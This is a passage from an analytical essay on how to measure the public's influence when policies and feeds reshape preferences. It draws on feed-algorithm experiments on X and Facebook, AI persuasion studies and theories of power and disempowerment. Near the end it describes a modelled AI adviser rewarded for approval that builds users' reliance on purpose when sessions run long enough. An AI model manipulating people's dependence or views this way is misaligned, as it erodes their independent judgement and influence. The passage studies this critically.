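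Timing is also a problem. A typical national poll includes only a couple of dozen people from each state, so the model also uses data from other years and fills gaps between polls. The score for 1950 may therefore partly reflect a 1952 survey, taken after a new law had passed. If people had already reacted to the law, some of policy's effect on opinion would look like opinion's effect on policy. The published estimates allow for random error in the scores, but that would not correct this timing error.

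The scores also can't show whether policy moves by the right amount. Mass and policy conservatism have separate scales, so a long-run effect of 0.33 does not mean that people get a third of what they ask for. Judging the amount requires comparing individual laws with opinion on the same laws. The political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips did this for 39 policies and found that state law matched majority opinion no more than half the time. Caughey and Warshaw find that about 40 percent of policies match the majority when an issue first arrives on the agenda, and about 70 percent three decades later. The increase is consistent with policy responding slowly to opinion, but some of it could come from people growing used to their laws.

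## An experiment on X's feed and political opinion

A narrow election win changes state policy so little that it is a weak test of how outcomes change preferences. Researchers can make much larger changes to what people receive on a social media platform, and can assign those changes at random. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with American users of X, formerly Twitter, which ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The experiment measured how a feed changes the people who read it, which the designers of the simulated recommender had to assume.

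X offered two feeds at the time. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered these posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. The polling firm YouGov recruited active users, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it until a second survey. 4,965 people completed both surveys, and 85 percent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

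Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues compared participants only with others who had started on the same feed, which gave them two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off.

### Opinions moved in one direction only

The table gives the averages for each group at the end of the experiment, in percent.

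| | Chronological throughout | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues Republicans consider important | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

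Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime (95 percent interval 0.7 to 8.7). They were also 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2), and 7.4 points less likely to view Zelensky positively (1.8 to 13.0). These intervals are wide, and with many survey questions, answers to a few could shift by chance. But people's scores on an index of all the questions on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). The change seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, although the sample is too small to compare subgroups reliably.

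Gauthier and colleagues combined partisanship and hostility between the parties in one measure and found no change. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on was −0.004 standard deviations. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the political measures. If it had reversed the effect of switching the algorithm on, the index would have fallen by 0.12. Instead the index rose by 0.02, and the published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If the two effects were equal and opposite, they would add up to zero, but they add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

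The raw averages show the same pattern. The three groups that had used the algorithm during or just before the experiment ended up with similar opinions, and only the people who used the chronological feed throughout differed. But people had chosen their starting feeds, and those who began on the chronological one were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated. Reweighting the sample to remove these differences did not change the results. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might still explain part of the asymmetry.

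In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, says they had not expected the effects to be so clearly one-directional. So they probably came up with their explanation for the asymmetry after seeing the result, and it needs evidence of its own.

### Accounts that users kept following

The explanation is that the algorithm introduces users to new accounts, which they follow and keep following after they leave the algorithmic feed. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological feed. Posts by political activists were 27 percent more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts by news organisations were 58 percent less common.

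Gauthier and colleagues also recorded which accounts 2,387 participants followed. People who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32), but they did not follow more liberal accounts. People who switched it off followed much the same accounts as those who kept it on.

Another comparison isolates the algorithm's effect on which accounts people follow. The extension recorded the chronological feed, which depends on those accounts, even for people who had been using the algorithmic feed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm raised the share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feed by 9.0 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5), an increase of 60 percent. No such difference existed before the experiment. Switching back to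 the chronological setting would therefore not restore the feed a user had before.

This is good evidence that the algorithm keeps influencing people through the accounts it led them to follow, but two gaps remain. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so nobody observed the full sequence in the same people. And because the algorithmic feed was the default, many who began on the chronological feed had presumably used the algorithm before. If the accounts they followed then had a lasting effect, their opinions should already have shifted. Perhaps their earlier exposure was brief, or the accounts the algorithm promoted in 2023 were new to them.

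### Which arrows the experiment covers

Here the feed is the outcome and political opinions are the preferences. The experiment provides evidence on some of the links between them.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feed setting → posts shown | Both feeds recorded for the same users |
| Feed setting → accounts followed | Random assignment |
| Accounts followed → chronological feed | Random assignment, with a small sample |
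| Feed setting → opinions | Random assignment |
| Opinions → accounts followed and posts shown | None |

The experiment therefore tests how what a system delivers affects what people want. It doesn't test how what people want affects the feed, which is what responsiveness measures. Some users may have followed conservative activists because their opinions had already shifted, and others may have shifted because of what those activists posted. The researchers randomised the feed setting but not the follow list or opinions, so the data can't separate these two explanations.

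The 0.12 is a total effect of the setting, not the coefficient c of the two-equation loop, because users kept clicking and following throughout the seven weeks, which could change their feeds again. We could try to estimate a slope by dividing 0.12 by the change in content. Among people who ran the extension at the end, switching the algorithm on raised the conservative share of the feed by 0.35 standard deviations, which gives 0.12/0.35, or about 0.35 standard deviations of opinion per standard deviation of content. But the setting may not be a valid instrument for conservative content, because the algorithm also removed more than half of the news posts, which could change opinions by itself.

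To measure the missing arrow, from opinions to the feed, a researcher would have to change people's opinions outside X and then record their feeds. The feeds might not change, because a feed algorithm can react to clicks and follows but not to survey answers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies in which conversations with AI models changed both attitudes and behaviour, and raised the share of people signing real petitions by more than 10 percentage points. Across the versions of the AI that the studies compared, the effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with the effects on behaviour.

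### A follow list that only grows

A small invented model shows what a stored follow list does to a loop. Let P be a user's conservatism, F the number of conservative accounts the user follows, and Y the number of conservative posts the user sees each day. All three are differences from their starting values, averaged over many users. The algorithm adds a posts a day when it is on:

Y = F + a

P = 0.5Y

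next week's F = F or P, whichever is larger

Under the last rule, users follow more accounts when P rises above the number they already follow, and never unfollow anyone. The table shows where the system settles if a = 4 when the algorithm is on.

| Stage | Posts added, a | Accounts, F | Posts seen, Y | Conservatism, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm on | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
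| Algorithm off | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Algorithm on again | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Algorithm off, follow list cleared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching the algorithm on for the first time adds four posts, which raise P by 2. Users then follow two more accounts, whose posts raise P by another 1, and so on. P rises to 2, 3, then 3.5 and approaches 4, as in a linear loop with a gain of 0.5. Switching the algorithm off removes the four added posts and lowers P by 2, but users don't unfollow any accounts, so the loop gain is zero. The gain is also zero when the algorithm is switched on again, because P does not exceed its earlier peak.

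So the same change of setting shifts users' preferences by 4 the first time and by 2 every time after that. An experiment that switched the algorithm off for experienced users would correctly measure an effect of 2, even though the algorithm had originally shifted their preferences by 4. To restore their old preferences, users would also have to clear their follow lists.

The effects of changing preferences also depend on history. Suppose users are on the chronological feed and an outside event adds 2 to P. They follow four more accounts, and P settles at 4. When the event ends, P falls only to 2, and the four extra posts a day remain. A temporary push had no long-run effect in the dated wage model, but here it permanently changes the outcome. Even a hard intervention that holds P at 0 leaves four extra posts a day for users who experienced the event and none for users who were never more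 conservative than that.

A temporary push could also have a lasting effect in the earlier legislature with two equilibria, but only if it moved the public past a threshold. With a growing follow list, every new peak has some lasting effect.

The result on X was more lopsided than this example. A half reversal would have lowered the opinion index by about 0.06, which lies outside the interval for switching off. The data would fit only if nearly all the persuasion came from the accounts that users follow and almost none from the added posts, or if opinions persisted by themselves.

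### Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram

In earlier experiments, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

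This experiment only switched the algorithm off, which had no effect on X either. The null result therefore doesn't show whether the algorithm had already changed opinions. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, raised a similar problem at the time. According to Stars and Stripes (2023), she argued that thousands of users had already joined very large groups before the experiment began, and that these groups would have flooded a chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off doesn't remove users from their groups, just as it doesn't change which accounts they follow.

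Another possible reason, listed in Iyer's (2023) *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, is that the participants' friends mostly stayed on the algorithmic feed, which could still influence what those friends posted and hence what participants saw. An experiment on individuals may therefore miss part of the effect of switching the algorithm off for everyone on a platform.

A second experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), is harder to reconcile with the follow-list explanation. For three months, the researchers showed 23,377 Facebook users fewer posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning, reducing such posts from 53.7 to 36.2 percent of what the users saw. If posts from accounts people have chosen help sustain their opinions, showing fewer of them should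 have weakened those opinions a little. But none of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

The studies' results may differ partly because they measured different outcomes. Most of Nyhan and colleagues' measures concerned polarisation, extremity and consistency with a person's own side, and hostility between the parties did not change on X either. Facebook is also less political, with political posts making up about 7 percent of content for the median user, compared with about half of the posts recorded on X, though the two studies classified posts differently. Nyhan and colleagues warn that adding like-minded content might have a larger effect than removing it, and that they could not capture the effects of years of earlier use. However, they found no sign that the effect depended on how long people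 had been on Facebook.

Their data also show a small part of the effect that the missing arrow represents. When users saw a like-minded post, they were more likely to comment on it or share it than before, by 0.13 standard deviations. On an ordinary feed, that behaviour might have brought some of the like-minded posts back, but the experiment kept ranking them lower.

Leaving a platform cuts off both the algorithm and the followed accounts, as in the last row of the follow-list example. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In another, before the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect was not significant at the researchers' threshold.

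### How long persuasion by AI lasts

The final survey in the X experiment took place while people were still on their assigned feeds, so it cannot show how long the new opinions would have lasted without further posts. Experiments with conversational AI can measure how long opinion changes last, because researchers can survey people again after the conversation ends.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models try to persuade British adults of positions on political issues. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports a similar figure, about a third, for conversations that changed support for a candidate.

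A later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), followed people for longer. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers surveyed 2,782 of them again five to ten months later.

| Persuader | Effect at once | Effect after 5 to 10 months | 95 percent interval |
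|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

Unlike departures in the wage, the effect did not fade at a constant rate. If 40 percent had remained after one month and each further month had removed the same proportion, only 1 percent would have been left after five months. About 14 percent of the AI's original effect remained, and the lower end of the interval is 3 percent. The two experiments used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the change disappears within weeks and a small part stays.

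These experiments measure how an AI's arguments affect people's opinions when those opinions can't affect which position the AI defends. The researchers chose the position, so a person's wishes could affect how the AI argued but not what it argued for. If an assistant adapted its positions to its users, their opinions would also affect what it argued for.

If opinions formed on the feed faded as fast as those formed in conversation, people who switched the algorithm off for seven weeks would have lost more than half of its effect. They showed no such loss, which suggests that something kept renewing the effect, most likely the accounts they still followed. But the effect of months of posts may also last longer than that of fifteen minutes of argument.

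Even a small lasting effect could matter if exposure is frequent, and the 2026 experiment's researchers expect the consequences to depend on how often people talk to AI. Suppose someone discusses the same issue with an AI once a month, the AI always argues for the same side, and at least 14 percent of each conversation's 12.9-point effect lasts. By the tenth conversation, the lasting effects of the first nine would add up to at least 16 points. This total is probably too high because it assumes that every conversation persuades as well as the first, and someone whose agreement is already near 100 has little room to move.

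## Which effect should count as human influence

If a feed or a chatbot can change what people want, some of the effects of their wishes may be someone else's doing, so anyone measuring human influence has to decide which reactions to include. Three imagined societies show why this decision matters. In each, the wage is $10, the public wants $10, and the two wage equations apply, where b is how strongly the legislature reacts to the public and c is how strongly the public reacts to the wage.

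In society A, the legislature responds to public opinion (b = 0.5), and the wage does not affect opinion (c = 0). In society B, the legislature barely responds to opinion (b = 0.1), but every raise makes the public want a much higher wage (c = 8). In society C, the legislature ignores the public (b = 0), and people want whatever wage they have (c = 1).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled effect, per dollar the public wants | 50 cents | 10 cents | 0 |
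| Total effect of a one-dollar push to opinion | 50 cents | 50 cents | 0 |
| Rise in the wage the public wants after that push | $1 | $5 | $1 |
| Final rise in the wage if a lobby first gets a dollar added | $1 | $5 | $1 |

No real public would want eight dollars more for each dollar it gets. The number is this large only so that A and B have the same total effect.

### What preferences do, whatever produced them

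B's public has a fifth of the influence that A's has, as measured by the controlled effect. The best reason to accept this measure is in the last row of the table. B's loop amplifies every change in the wage, including changes that did not start with the public. If a lobby gets $1 added to the wage, the wage ends up $5 higher, because the first dollar makes the public ask for more. A push to opinion therefore changes the wage by a tenth as much as an equal push to the legislature in B, and by half as much in A. This ratio always equals b. If outside influences on opinion and on the legislature varied independently and equally, those on opinion would account for 20 percent of the variation in A's wages but only 1 percent in B's.

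B's public also has to wait longer. If the legislature acts once per four-year term, A's public has its 50 cents after one term, while B's has only 34 cents after five terms. Anyone who could stop B's public from reacting to raises would cut its influence to 10 cents without interfering with the legislature.

### What people get in the world they live in

A defender of the total effect can answer that nobody lives in a society where opinion stays fixed when wages change. A union deciding whether to pay for a campaign needs to know what the wage will be afterwards, and a successful campaign would raise it by 50 cents in either society. Even the extra 40 cents in B were granted by the legislature in response to what people wanted.

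The employers' association that always brought the wage back to its old level is an even better example in favor of counting the total effect. The workers' preferences had a large controlled effect, but it would be strange to tell those workers that they had influence.

So a study should report the total effect, but it seems a poor basis for comparing how much say two publics have. After the push, A's public wants $11 and B's wants $15, but both have $10.50. The amount B's public wanted had to rise five times as much as the amount A's public wanted to get the same raise.

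### Leaving out only the feedback judged illegitimate

Suppose B's public reacts to raises for two reasons. People see that local shops survived the last raise and conclude that it is safe to ask for another. The governing party also advertises each raise with invented figures about its benefits. The controlled effect excludes both reactions and the total effect includes both, but only the advertising looks like a reason to discount what people want. People who revise their wishes after seeing the results are exercising judgement, and a measure that excludes those revisions would favour publics that never learn.

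A path-specific effect can block the advertising and leave the learning in place. Each extra dollar of wage raises demand by eight dollars. If the advertising accounts for two of those dollars, c falls to 6 and the effect is 0.1/(1 − 0.6), or 25 cents. Blocking a quarter of the reaction halves the effect because the reduction compounds each time around the loop. If the advertising accounts for half of the reaction, the effect is 17 cents.

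But the number now depends on a moral judgement. Farquhar and colleagues made one when they let their recommender gain users' loyalty but did not reward it for changing users' tastes. Two analysts who agree about every cause in B could still report 25 and 50 cents because one regards the advertisements as manipulation and the other as ordinary politics. They could publish the effect under both judgements, which would at least show readers how much the disagreement matters. They would also have to separate the two reactions, which may be impossible if the advertisements change how people interpret what happened to the shops.

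### A satisfied public without influence

All three effects are zero in C, although its people have exactly the wage they want. They would be just as content with $5 if the legislature chose $5, so we can't tell from their contentment whether they have any influence over the wage.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) develops this thought into a definition of power. A person's power is the value they can still guarantee by their own choices, whatever the other party, here an AI adviser, does. The definition follows Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom, on which a person under someone else's arbitrary will is unfree even if that will is never exercised. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from a similar conception of human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. C's people could attain only one goal,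 the wage they happen to have.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, found that users sometimes gave favourable ratings to interactions that could disempower them. It also tested preference models, which AI developers train to predict human ratings, and found that standard ones neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged potentially disempowering responses. Satisfaction scores would therefore be a risky substitute for a measure of influence.

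### When power shapes the preferences

C's zero is correct as a measure of influence. Society A becomes a harder case if a single employer owns its only newspaper and prints stories until the public wants a wage of $9. The legislature then lowers the wage to $9.50, as the employer hoped. The controlled, total and path-specific effects are all still 50 cents per dollar, because the legislature responds to opinion as much as before. A more responsive legislature would give the employer more control over wages. Blocking feedback from the wage to opinion doesn't exclude the newspaper's influence, because that influence doesn't come from the wage.

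In *Power: A Radical View*, the sociologist Steven Lukes described this kind of power as a third dimension, the power to shape people's desires so that no dispute arises. Robert Dahl had studied who wins open disputes, and Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had added the power to keep disputes off the agenda. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013) quotes Lukes's book as saying that getting others to want what you want them to want may be "the supreme exercise of power".

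One reply is to measure the newspaper's influence separately. If the owner can move opinion by a dollar and each dollar of opinion moves the wage by 50 cents, the owner can move the wage by 50 cents. A study could report b alongside who moves opinion and by how much. This would separate the legislature's behaviour from the origin of people's wishes, which seems right because a legislature that ignores opinion calls for better elections, while the dominance of a single newspaper calls for a second one.

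But the analyst still has to say what people would want without the owner's influence, which is a standard criticism of Lukes. According to Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013), Lukes defines people's interests by what they would hypothetically want, because their preferences under power don't represent their real interests. A causal model can't determine what they would want until someone specifies what replaces the newspaper. People would want different things with no newspaper, a union newspaper or ten competing newspapers. Choosing the replacement is like choosing the value at which to hold later preferences, except that nobody can derive a natural choice of replacement from the model.

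The work of James Scott and Jon Elster complicates the diagnosis. Scott argued that subordinate people often see their situation clearly and only act as if they accepted it. If that is true of C, its people want more than $10 but are afraid to say so, and c = 1 describes their survey answers rather than what they want. Elster wrote about adaptive preferences, where people limit their desires to what seems feasible, which can happen without anyone manipulating them. An analyst computing a path-specific effect would then have to decide whether resignation counts as learning, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle that.

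Another reply is to judge outcomes by what people wanted at the start, which avoids hypothetical desires. Oberman's disempowerment index is the value the person could have attained without the AI adviser minus the value of what actually happens, both measured by the person's initial preferences. Suppose C's people originally wanted $10, the legislature cut the wage to $8, and they came to want $8. By their initial preferences, they are $2 short. The drawback is that they would also be $2 short if they had honestly learned that $8 saved jobs and came to prefer it for that reason. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work, and the model so far covers only how much advice they follow.

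### If representation forms preferences

Some political theorists think the search for untouched preferences is a mistake. Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022) describes Lisa Disch's challenge to what Disch calls the "bedrock norm", that representatives should respond to their constituents. The norm presupposes that citizens settle what they want before they encounter politics. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), Disch points out that researchers who expect governments to respond to preferences keep finding that preferences depend on context. Disch thinks the fault lies in the expectation rather than in the public. On this view, representatives always help to form the groups and demands they speak for. Legitimacy then depends on reflexivity, which is roughly how far the system invites people to contest what representatives claim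 on their behalf.

Jane Mansbridge's ideal is for representatives and constituents to influence each other. In *Recursive Representation in the Representative System*, she imagines both sides listening, revising their views, responding, and then listening again. *Recursive Representation* (2022) argues that laws made this way would be easier to defend and that people would experience them as more legitimate.

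By that standard, C fails because influence runs only from the legislature to the public. A also does poorly, because its public never reconsiders anything in light of what the legislature does. B has influence in both directions, though very little runs from the public to the legislature. A single effect cannot express the ideal, because describing an exchange takes at least b and c. Even with both numbers, a researcher could not tell a conversation from a party advertising with invented figures without also looking at reflexivity, for instance at whether opponents of the raise can be heard. These theories therefore give a reason not to discount all feedback, but b is still needed, because if it is zero, constituents may be talking to representatives who never act on what they hear.

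Anticipatory representation exposes a weakness in the controlled effect. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, describes it as one of several forms of representation beyond keeping election promises. In this form, legislators act on what they expect voters to want at the next election. An analyst who changes what people want now but holds what they will want later fixed may find no effect, even though the legislators are responding only to voters. Mansbridge judges these forms by the quality of deliberation in the whole system rather than by the link between one representative and one district.

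The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes Mansbridge's selection model, in which voters choose a representative who already shares their aims and so have less need to monitor or punish them. If opinion changes halfway through a term, such a representative may not change position. In that case, a study that ended before the next election would find that voters had no influence, even though they had chosen the representative.

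### What the proposed disempowerment indicators would capture

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence for the economy, culture and politics. Most of them measure none of the three effects.

| Indicator | Effect it measures | Possible relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income, and how wealth divides between AI-heavy and other industries | None | May predict a later fall in b |
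| Share of major company decisions that AI makes, and AI spending without supervision | None | Who decides, but not whose wishes count |
| Share of popular content that AI produces, relationships with AI, changes in how culture spreads | None | How exposed preferences are to AI |
| Complexity of laws, and AI's role in law, policy and security | None | Whether people can follow what government does |
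| How effectively democratic mechanisms influence outcomes | Controlled or total, depending on the study | Direct evidence of influence |

Suppose an AI system took over wage-setting in A and followed the legislature's old rule. AI would make every decision about wages, but both effects would still be 50 cents. A military government, meanwhile, could ignore the public without using any AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* likewise notes that many proposed metrics don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may simply be getting more done. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that collects such indicators, has the same problem, because AI and people can both gain influence over the same system.

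The indicators make more sense as warnings. If institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work, a falling labour share might come before a fall in b. Researchers could test that by comparing b in places or industries where AI does much of the work with b in those where it does little, but they would need a baseline. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the 2025 argument depends on how well society already serves people, and that the rest of the argument needs re-examination if that starting level is wrong. The modest estimates for American states are one possible baseline for policy.

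*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests adding interviews and self-reports, asking whether people can predict what a system will do, and testing whether human overseers rubber-stamp AI decisions. The last idea is the closest to a measure of influence. A tester sends the overseer cases that deserve an objection and counts how many get one. This would show whether the overseer exercises any judgement, but not whether an objection changes what happens. A reader commented that overseers may also stay silent for institutional reasons, such as fear of liability. Self-reports would be weakest in a society like C, because people there would report that all was well.

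Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, instead count decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. They track how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems replace two members, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. If AI systems replace a third, they can decide without the two remaining people, who can no longer decide anything by themselves.

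This is close to the controlled effect because it depends on how members vote, not why. It would also miss an AI member that votes exactly as the public instructs, and a human member who repeats what a chatbot recommended. Moon and Boudreaux treat AI control of the agenda as a separate way for people to lose agency, which covers the power that Bachrach and Baratz described, but control over desires is still not counted.

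A single measurement may also go out of date because using a system can itself change b. In Oberman's model, a person follows the adviser in a fraction ε of cases and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each round, a share δ of this reliance fades, and the adviser's messages add a share η of whatever independence remains:

next round's ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

If η stays constant, reliance settles at η/(η + δ), which is 50 percent when both rates are 10 percent and 83 percent when fading (δ) slows to 2 percent. An adviser rewarded for approval may find it worthwhile to build reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. A limit on influence that is checked only at the start therefore guarantees almost nothing about later rounds. An outside cap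 that stays in force limits the loss of what the person can guarantee, but it can't recover value already lost.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who notice that they are losing influence may organise, and Jedlička expects the resulting conflict to redirect or reverse some trends. A total effect measured over decades would include these reactions, provided that the analyst lets institutions respond along with opinion, but a forecast that extends today's decline in b would omit them.

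### What a study needs to state

Suppose a study reports that the public's influence on the minimum wage is 0.45. Readers cannot interpret that figure, or compare it with another, unless the study states five things:

- The preference variable (absolute preferences, relative preferences or votes, for example) and its unit. Comparing A with B makes sense only if a dollar of demand means the same in both.
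- The kind of change (one-off, lasting or fixed), what produced it, and whether legislators could have reacted to that cause directly.
- What the analyst held fixed, and at which value. This includes prices and party control as well as later preferences. If the analyst blocked some feedback as illegitimate, readers need to know which feedback and why.
- The horizon, with the length of any lasting push and whether an election fell within it.
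- The denominator, which may be the size of the original push or the change in preferences by a stated date.

In the damping case of the dated wage model, the size of the effect depends on whether the wage change is divided by the push or by the actual change in preferences. Four years into the lasting push, equivalent to a one-dollar shift, the wage is up 38 cents, or 0.38 per dollar of push. By then the public wants a wage only 85 cents higher than before, so the effect is 0.45 per dollar of actual change in preferences.

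With that information, someone else could check the 0.45. It means that four years into a lasting push to the wage people want, the legal wage had risen by 45 cents for each dollar that the wanted wage had risen, with later preferences and the legal wage free to affect each other.
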